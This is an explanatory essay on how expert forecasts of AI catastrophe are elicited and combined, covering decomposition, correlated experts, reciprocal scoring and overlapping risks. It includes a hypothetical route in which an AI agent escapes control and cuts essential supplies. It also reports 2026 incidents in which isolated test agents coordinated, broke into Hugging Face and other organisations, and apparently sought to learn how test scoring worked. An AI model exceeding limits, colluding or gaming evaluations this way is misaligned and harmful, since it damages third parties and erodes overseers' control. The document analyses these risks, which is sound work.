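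A causal model can include knowledge that a base rate leaves out, but a detailed story can also seem more likely than it is. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional analysts at a forecasting conference to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in the coming year. They asked another group for the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the same break would occur. The invasion gave people a reason for the break, but the two events together can't be more likely than the break alone. Even so, the average estimate for both was more than three times as high (0.47% against 0.14%).

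Recent events influence estimates in a similar way. One Delphi expert had read on social media about a coding agent that deleted part of a company's database, and imagined the same thing happening to aviation records. This is a reasonable way to notice a danger, but an expert can't tell from one anecdote how many thousands of agents did the same job without trouble.

Learning from other experts helps most when they know different things. In at least one round, the Delphi panel saw an AI-generated summary of members' comments as well as the comments themselves. If members have read the same papers and then read each other, their errors will tend to be similar. For *n* experts whose errors have a correlation of *ρ* with one another,

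effective number of independent experts = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

With 120 experts and a correlation of only 0.1, the effective number of independent experts is about nine. A larger panel would barely help, because that number cannot exceed 1/*ρ*, or ten.

### Splitting a catastrophe into steps

One remedy is to ask experts for the chance of each step on the way to a catastrophe, assuming the earlier steps have happened, and multiply the answers. Here is an invented forecast for one route to a million deaths over ten years.

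| Step, assuming those above it | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI agent escapes its developer's control and keeps running elsewhere | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| People fail to shut it down for months | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| It disables power, water or food supplies in several countries | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| More than a million people die as a result | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| **All four steps** | **0.01%** | **0.16%** | **2.6%** |

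Each of the four steps is uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, so their product is uncertain by a factor of 16 either way, and the highest answer is 256 times the lowest. If the errors are independent, some will cancel out and the typical error is nearer a factor of four. They may not be independent, because someone who is too pessimistic about one step is probably too pessimistic about the others.

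The method also tends to give answers that are too low if people forget that the steps are linked. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver described six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican presidential nomination. With a 50% chance at each, Trump's overall chance was about 2%. He won the nomination the next year. One surprise doesn't prove the estimate wrong, but a candidate who has cleared four hurdles is probably stronger than he first looked, so his chance at the fifth should be above 50%. In the AI example, an agent that has evaded its developer for months is probably more capable than most, which should raise the chance that it can do serious damage.

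Leaving out other routes also lowers the result. The 0.16% covers only an escaped agent that attacks essential supplies. If three other routes, including deliberate misuse, were equally likely and independent, the total would be about 0.64%. People are bad at allowing for what a list omits. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. When the researchers removed major causes, people gave "all other problems" only a little more weight, far less than the missing causes deserved.

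Listing more causes can raise an estimate. When Tversky and Derek Koehler asked students in the 1990s how likely it was that a person had died of natural causes, the average answer was 58%. When they asked separately about heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, the answers added up to 73%. Dividing an event into successive steps tends to lower the estimate, while dividing it into alternative causes tends to raise it. A survey organiser could therefore push estimates towards a preferred answer by choosing how to divide the question.

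In experiments with 280 people, published in 1994, Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong found that decomposition improved estimates of extreme and very uncertain quantities, but often worsened estimates of more ordinary ones. This is encouraging, because AI catastrophe is extreme and uncertain. But the researchers could check their participants' answers against known figures, and nobody can check estimates of the four steps above that way.

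In 2021, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the risk from AI systems that seek power by dividing it into six steps and multiplying their probabilities. He got about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070, and later raised his estimate to more than 10%. Perhaps the main benefit of his work is that a critic who thinks 5% is far too high or too low can say which of the six probabilities is wrong.

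### The break-ins of 2026

Breaking an event into steps also makes it easier to learn from near misses. Aviation regulators study near collisions because they are much more common than crashes and often have the same causes. If one near collision in 1,000 ends in a crash, 50 near collisions a year would mean about one crash every 20 years. For AI, nobody knows what fraction of incidents would become catastrophes.

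Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to the Anadolu Agency.

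None of the survey results covered so far reflects these disclosures. The Forum and the Delphi study collected their answers in 2025. The UN and AXA surveys and the latest expert panel on catastrophe also closed before the disclosures.

When evidence confirms one step, a forecaster should at most divide her overall estimate by the chance she had given that step. A forecaster who had given the first step in the example a 40% chance might now say 60%, which would raise her overall estimate from 0.16% to 0.24%. Certainty about that step would raise it only to 0.4%. A forecaster who had already given the step a 90% chance could raise her estimate only slightly.

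The incidents may also provide evidence about later steps. OpenAI did not conclude that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. That delay is a reason to be less confident that developers will notice an escape quickly. But people did notice, and OpenAI moved to contain the agents. The attack provides almost no evidence about whether AI agents could disable food supplies or whether a million people would die if they did.

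The agents were taking a test of hacking skills, and METR thought their main aim was to learn how the scoring worked. Their behavior is evidence that agents will ignore limits in pursuit of a task, but much weaker evidence that they would try to harm people.

A forecaster who doesn't use steps can ask how much more likely the incidents were if AI is on course for catastrophe than if it isn't. If they were twice as likely, a 2% estimate becomes about 4%. To raise the estimate to 20%, they would have to be about 12 times as likely, which is hard to justify because incidents like these could easily happen even if AI never causes a catastrophe.

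A near miss can reveal a risk and also lead people to reduce it. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after the July attack, and other developers may have checked their own test environments. But in experiments published in 2008, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found that people who learned of a near miss on a project tended to treat it as a success and became more willing to take risks. An AI developer could similarly decide that its safeguards were adequate because nobody died in the attack.

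### Questions that resolve soon

Forecasters could also answer questions about incidents like these before they happen. Suppose one forecaster expects two serious break-ins by AI agents next year and another expects ten. If break-ins occur at random and six happen, that result is about five times as likely under the second forecast as under the first. Five years without a catastrophe would be almost as likely under a 10% forecast as under a 1% forecast, so it would give little reason to prefer either one.

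It is hard to estimate the risk of catastrophe from break-ins because a forecaster can be right about how often agents misbehave but wrong about whether the damage could spread. This may partly explain why accuracy on the tournament's resolved questions had almost no correlation with long-run views. Questions about specific steps toward catastrophe, such as how long developers take to detect an escaped agent, should be more informative than another question about exam scores, though nobody has shown that the answers predict catastrophes.

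Incident counts are also hard to compare over time. A count could double because AI agents have become more dangerous, because companies run twice as many of them, or because a new law makes companies report incidents they used to keep quiet. A good survey question would therefore specify who counts the incidents and ask for a rate, such as break-ins per million hours of agent use.

Karger and colleagues argued in 2022 that improving forecasts of events only one to five years away would save a great many lives in expectation. For AI, five years of warning may be enough to build a safeguard, even if forecasts for 2050 remain poor.

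### Scoring forecasters against one another

For questions that won't resolve for decades, the 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting one another's answers. Karger, Monrad and colleagues had tested the method in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021) on questions that resolved within four weeks.

Researchers randomly divided 1,284 people into three groups and asked them about ten outcomes on 30 June 2021, including COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. One group competed for prizes based on accuracy, another competed to match a panel of superforecasters, and the third could win prizes only by lottery. The typical person in the matching group was as accurate as the typical person in the accuracy group, and both were more accurate than the lottery group. The matching group did slightly worse than the accuracy group on a second measure, which covered each person's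 full range of estimates.

This experiment is good evidence that the method makes people try harder than they would without an incentive. It is weaker evidence about AI catastrophe, because the superforecasters were competing to be accurate on questions that would soon resolve, so anyone trying to match them was in effect trying to predict the actual outcomes. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) makes a related criticism, that the experiment was closer to scoring people against a trusted proxy than to having panels predict each other, and raises the question of whether the results would hold elsewhere.

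Two panels that predict only each other's answers can agree on a bad one. Karger and colleagues give an example in which Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and win a prize only if their answers match. They win if they all guess zero without doing any work, just as they would if they all answered 500 million, the figure that careful modelling would produce. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always works hard, they do best by working hard too. The researchers therefore recommend using forecasters with strong records, anonymous teams and prizes for good explanations.

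These precautions deal with laziness and cheating but not with a mistake that everyone shares. The researchers' formal model assumes that each forecaster's information is correct on average, so individual errors cancel. Critics of the surveys doubt that this is true of experts on AI catastrophe.

A second study showed that forecasters can agree closely and still be wrong. In August 2020, two separate teams of proven forecasters estimated how many American lives each of 13 pandemic policies would save. They ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. But their median forecast for COVID-19 deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and the official count was just under 379,000. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000 deaths, but nearly 317,000 people had died that year by the end of September. Some of the ranking agreed with later research on which policies worked, so the teams may have been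 better at comparing policies than at predicting how many people would die.

Reciprocal scoring can also discourage people from reporting what they think. Of the 19 forecasters who completed an anonymous survey afterwards, seven said they had sometimes given forecasts that differed from their true beliefs, though usually only slightly. An AI expert with an unusual reason to worry would be tempted to do the same. Asking for her own forecast separately, as the 2022 tournament did, reduces the temptation, but she is not rewarded for that forecast.

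## Risks that overlap or cause one another

Adding up experts' probabilities for individual risks wouldn't give the overall chance of an AI catastrophe, even if every probability were right, because the risks are connected. Survey organisers usually ask about risks one at a time, but the same disaster can fall under several headings, one disaster can set off another, and a single cause can make many of them more likely.

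### Three kinds of connection

If a terrorist group used an AI model to design a virus that killed two million people, the attack could fall under five of the 33 headings on the World Economic Forum's list. It would count as an adverse outcome of AI, a release of a biological weapon and an infectious disease, because the infectious disease entry covers "man-made pathogens". It could also count as an adverse outcome of biotechnology and as armed conflict, which the Forum defines to include terrorism. This double counting does little harm if a reader only wants to compare headings, but a government that set aside money for each heading in proportion to its expected harm would budget for the same attack five times.

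When one risk triggers another, two separate events occur. The World Economic Forum gives the example of an automated early-warning system that misreads a missile test, which prompts a rival's AI system to respond and starts a war. The war is a further harm, so it is right to count both it and the AI failure, but estimates of the chance of war should account for the effect of AI failures. The Forum also describes a slower chain, in which automation puts people out of work, unemployment increases inequality, and inequality divides societies.

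A common cause raises several risks together without any of them triggering another. If AI companies are racing, one might skip the tests that would have shown its model could help hackers, while another releases a model it can't control. Saeri and colleagues list the race itself as one of their 24 risks, "competitive dynamics", and define its harm as making developers more likely to release unsafe systems. An expert therefore had to decide whether to attribute deaths from such a system to the race, the system or both.

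### Counting votes for links

The World Economic Forum asks respondents directly how risks cause one another. Each respondent sees ten risks chosen at random from a list of 33 and, for each, names up to five other risks it is likely to trigger. The Forum then draws a map with a line for each link that at least 25% of respondents named, and larger dots for risks that respondents often named as a cause or consequence.

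In the latest survey, 934 people answered the part on links between risks. If they all worked through their ten risks, about 283 of them were shown AI as a risk. A link from AI then needed roughly 71 votes to appear on the map, assuming the 25% cut-off refers to people who were shown the risk. Someone who picked five consequences at random would choose any given one about 16% of the time, so the cut-off removes a lot of noise. But with 283 people the margin of error is about five percentage points, so a link with 23% support may be no weaker than one with 27%, even though only the second appears.

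Inequality was the most connected risk, followed by economic downturn. The World Economic Forum's map links AI to 13 other risks, including unemployment, misinformation, cyber insecurity and disruption to infrastructure. War, weapons of mass destruction and infectious disease are not among them, although the Forum's chapter on AI discusses accidental war and AI-designed bioweapons.

The missing links don't show that respondents thought these outcomes impossible, because the question favours likely consequences over terrible ones. Suppose every respondent asked about AI thought that an AI disaster would have a 10% chance of starting a war. War would get no votes if they could all think of five likelier consequences, but it could get a vote from every one of them if they could think of only four. The conditional probability of war given an AI disaster is 10% in both cases.

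A large number of votes can also be misleading. Inequality will almost certainly be a serious problem in 2036 whether or not AI causes any harm. A respondent could reasonably name it as a consequence of AI while thinking AI would make it only slightly worse. To measure AI's effect, the Forum would need to know how likely or severe inequality would be with and without the AI disaster.

In its 2024 survey, the United Nations showed each respondent five of 28 risks. For each one, respondents named the risk most likely to cause it, the risk that would most worsen its impact, and the risk most likely to result from it. Geopolitical tensions were the most connected risk, with the highest published "connection strength" score (155) and large-scale war as their strongest link. The UN doesn't explain how it calculated the scores, so readers can't convert them into percentages or probabilities.

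Some of the strongest links in the UN's survey may be overlaps. Biorisks scored 125, the third-highest figure, presumably because so many respondents connected them with a new pandemic. But the UN defines biorisks as the danger from disease outbreaks, so a new pandemic is a biorisk rather than a separate event that biorisks trigger. The UN notes that respondents generally saw the strongest links between risks in the same category.

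AI isn't among the ten risks with the highest connection scores, and it appears in that table only as a consequence of another risk. The UN's format puts AI at a disadvantage because respondents could name only one risk for each question, so a risk that slightly worsens every other could easily look isolated. If every respondent ranked AI second among the things that could worsen each of the other 27 risks, it would get no votes.

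### The chance of at least one catastrophe

Saeri and colleagues' panel estimated the chance of catastrophe over five years at 21.5%, 21.0%, 18.0%, 16.6% and 12.8% for the five risks it rated most severe. The chance that at least one of these catastrophes happens also depends on how likely they are to happen together (their joint probability), so the five figures only set limits on it.

Imagine 1,000 possible versions of the next five years. Dangerous AI capabilities cause a catastrophe in 215 of them. If the other four risks strike only in those same 215 versions, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 21.5%. If no two ever strike in the same version, the numbers add up to 899, so the chance is 89.9%. In general,

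largest single probability ≤ chance of at least one ≤ sum of the probabilities

with the upper limit capped at 100%. If the five risks are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (0.785 × 0.790 × 0.820 × 0.834 × 0.872) = 63%

| How the five risks are linked | At least one | All five |
|---|---|---|
| They overlap as much as possible | 21.5% | 12.8% |
| They are independent | 63% | 0.02% |
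| No two ever happen together | 89.9% | 0% |

Assuming that the risks are independent is therefore cautious for some users of the estimates but not for others. An official concerned with whether any catastrophe happens gets a higher probability than if the risks are assumed to overlap. But an insurer that covers all five gets a far lower probability that they all happen together, which would bankrupt it.

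The chance that at least one of the five risks occurs is probably between 21.5% and 63%, because the risks seem more likely to occur together than to exclude one another. The first two partly describe the same events, and a race between developers would make both more likely. The main argument for a figure above 63% is that one catastrophe might frighten governments into preventing the rest, but this effect seems weaker than the overlap.

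The probabilities add up to 0.899, which is the average number of headings under which a catastrophe occurs. This sum is the same in every row of the table. With maximum overlap, each future with a catastrophe counts under about four headings on average.

For a longer list, the sum can exceed 100%. Eighteen risks at 10% each add up to 180%, while the chance of at least one would be 85% if they were independent. Saeri and colleagues warn readers not to conclude that their experts think some catastrophe is highly probable. They didn't ask the experts for that probability, and they think the outcomes are likely to be correlated. Their categories also overlap. The researchers who built the list put each published risk in the category that fitted it best, but didn't claim that it fitted only one. The limits of 21.5% and 89.9% are approximate too, because different groups of experts rated the five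 risks.

### Asking about the links

A few more questions would narrow the range considerably. The panel's two most likely catastrophes are dangerous capabilities (21.5%) and weapons and cyberattacks (21.0%). An organiser could ask, "If AI-enabled weapons or cyberattacks cause a catastrophe, what is the chance that dangerous capabilities do too?" If the answer is 80%, the chance of both is 0.80 × 21.0% = 16.8%. The chance of at least one is then 21.5% + 21.0% − 16.8% = 25.7%, compared with 38% if they were independent.

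The organiser would also have to say whether one event can count as both catastrophes. Otherwise, an expert who answers 80% might mean either that the two are the same event or that one usually leads to the other.

Conditional questions can also change a ranking. In an invented example, an AI failure has a 10% chance of happening and would kill 100,000 people directly, while a war would kill a million. The chance of war is 2% without the AI failure and 32% with it, or 5% overall (0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 32%).

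| | Expected deaths, each risk on its own | Expected deaths, with AI credited for the wars it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| AI failure | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| War | 50,000 | 20,000 |
| Total | 60,000 | 60,000 |

Suppose a war would kill one million people, and AI failures raise its chance from 2% to 5%. The increase adds 30,000 expected deaths, which an analyst could count under either war or AI. If AI also causes 10,000 expected deaths directly, war ranks first when the 30,000 are counted under war (50,000 to 10,000), and AI ranks first when they are counted under AI (40,000 to 20,000). An analyst who adds them to AI must also subtract them from war, or the total will rise from 60,000 to 90,000.

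The new ranking helps in deciding what to prevent, but it can also mislead. Preventing every AI failure would save 40,000 lives in expectation. A treaty that prevented the war whatever its cause would still save 50,000, not the 20,000 in the last column. Budgets are better based on how many deaths each measure would prevent than on how the deaths are divided among the risks.

The calculation also assumes that AI failures cause the extra wars. If hostility between two countries makes both AI failures and war more likely, war will often follow an AI failure without being caused by it. A careful organiser would therefore also ask how likely war would be if the AI failure had been prevented and everything else had stayed the same.

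A cross-impact matrix extends this approach to a long list of risks. It is a grid with every risk listed along both the side and the top, and each box records how the row's risk would change the chance of the column's risk. A computer picks risks one at a time, decides at random whether each happens, adjusts the chances of the others, and repeats the process thousands of times. In 1,000 runs of the example above, about 100 would have an AI failure, and 32 of those would also have a war. Another 18 runs would have a war but no AI failure.

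Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed the method in the 1960s. In a 1968 paper, Gordon and H. Hayward tested it on the earlier American decision to deploy Minuteman nuclear missiles. Vanessa Schweizer and Brian O'Neill used a later version in 2014 to find which combinations of social and economic trends fit together in global scenarios for climate research. That version uses judgements of how strongly one trend promotes or restrains another, so it tests whether a scenario is consistent but does not estimate its probability.

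The main obstacle is the number of questions. For 33 risks, a full matrix needs 33 × 32 = 1,056 conditional probabilities, plus 33 probabilities for the risks themselves. At half a minute each, these 1,089 questions would take one person about nine hours. The Forum could divide them among its respondents, as it already does with its questions about links, but if 934 people answered ten conditional questions each, each question would get only about nine answers. For AI alone, 32 questions would cover every other risk on the list that it might trigger.

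Even a full matrix covers only pairs of risks, so it can't show that an AI failure and a pandemic might each be manageable alone but cause a famine together. A complete description of 33 risks that each either happen or don't would need about 8.6 billion probabilities.

### Scenarios with a shared driver

When many risks share an uncertain driver, it is simpler to ask experts about them under different assumptions about that driver. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI progress is very fast. Suppose also that five AI risks each have a 46% chance of causing a catastrophe if progress is very fast and a 6% chance if it isn't, and are otherwise independent. Each risk then has an overall 18% chance of causing a catastrophe, about the average for the Delphi panel's top five.

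If the five risks, each rated at 18%, were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 63%. Accounting for the shared driver reduces this to 47%, because the catastrophes are concentrated in futures with fast progress. But it raises the chance of all five from about 1 in 5,300 to 1 in 160. The organiser needs only 11 answers for this calculation, two for each risk and one for the chance of fast progress.

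Researchers have already used parts of this approach for AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel gave separate estimates for slow and rapid progress. In 2024 the Institute published a method for building "conditional trees" of questions about AI risk, in which forecasters estimate how likely later events are if earlier ones happen.

Saeri and colleagues' two scenarios work in a similar way, with extra safeguards as the shared driver. But that driver alone doesn't link the risks strongly. If the scenarios were equally likely and nothing else connected the top two risks, the chance of both catastrophes would be 3.0%, compared with 2.8% if the risks were independent. The overlap between the two risks' definitions probably matters much more.

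The United Nations wrote four scenarios for the world up to 2050, all driven by how well countries cooperate. In "Breakdown", cooperation collapses, ice shelves melt, and countries with AI and satellite data protect themselves while others can't. In "Breakthrough", strong cooperation ends a worldwide cybersecurity failure within hours. The UN based the scenarios partly on the links between risks in its survey and partly on a computer model from the University of Denver. It did not estimate how likely each scenario is.

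The UN's four scenarios differ in both the level of cooperation and the disaster, which is melting ice, disinformation, a pandemic or a cybersecurity failure. Readers therefore can't tell how much of the happier ending in "Breakthrough" comes from better cooperation and how much from an easier problem. Using the same cybersecurity failure in all four scenarios would have been a fairer test of the effect of cooperation.

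### AI as a multiplier

Much of the double counting would disappear if organisers stopped listing AI as a risk and instead asked how much it increases the other risks. The World Economic Forum already treats climate change this way, calling it a "structural force", a long-term shift that can change the speed, spread and scope of risks but is not itself a risk. The Forum also calls "technological acceleration" a structural force, yet it still gives AI its own entry on the list of risks. The British government comes closer to this approach, since it gives AI no score in its risk register and asks departments to consider how AI worsens other risks.

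There is a good case for rating AI as a multiplier on other risks, such as pandemics. Pandemic planners can work from past outbreaks, but there is no comparable record for "adverse outcomes of AI". A multiplier can also be less than one, so it can account for benefits. For example, AI might speed up vaccine research enough to make pandemics less deadly overall. The World Economic Forum's AI entry leaves out such benefits because it covers only "negative consequences".

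The size of a multiplier doesn't show how much expected harm AI adds. Suppose AI doubles the chance of a cyberattack that would kill 10,000 people, from 10% to 20%, and raises the chance of a pandemic that would kill ten million from 2% to 3%. The first change adds 1,000 expected deaths and the second adds 100,000, although its multiplier is only 1.5. A survey organiser who collects multipliers also has to collect the original probabilities and the harms.

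Loss of control is the main problem for this approach. Without AI, the chance of losing control of an AI system is zero, so multiplying it by any factor still gives zero. The World Economic Forum describes how people could gradually hand over so many decisions to machines that they lose their influence over the economy and government. None of the other 32 entries clearly covers this. If the Forum removed AI from the list, respondents who worry most about loss of control would have nowhere to record that concern. Judging by the Delphi panel's 17% for AI systems that pursue their own goals, experts don't consider loss of control a minor part of the danger.

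Counting AI only as part of other risks can also hide the value of making the AI itself safer. Saeri and colleagues point out that one model can help with cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons, so a safeguard built into the model could reduce all three. Suppose such a safeguard costs $50 million and would save ten government departments $10 million each. No department would pay for it alone, even though together they would save $100 million.

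The Forum lists extreme weather but not climate change, which suggests a compromise for AI. It could replace its broad AI entry with one for loss of control, and use conditional questions to measure how much AI adds to the risk of pandemics, wars and cyberattacks. It would still need a rule for borderline cases, such as an AI agent that escapes its developer and releases a virus. It could count the deaths under loss of control if no person intended the release, and under biological weapons if someone did.
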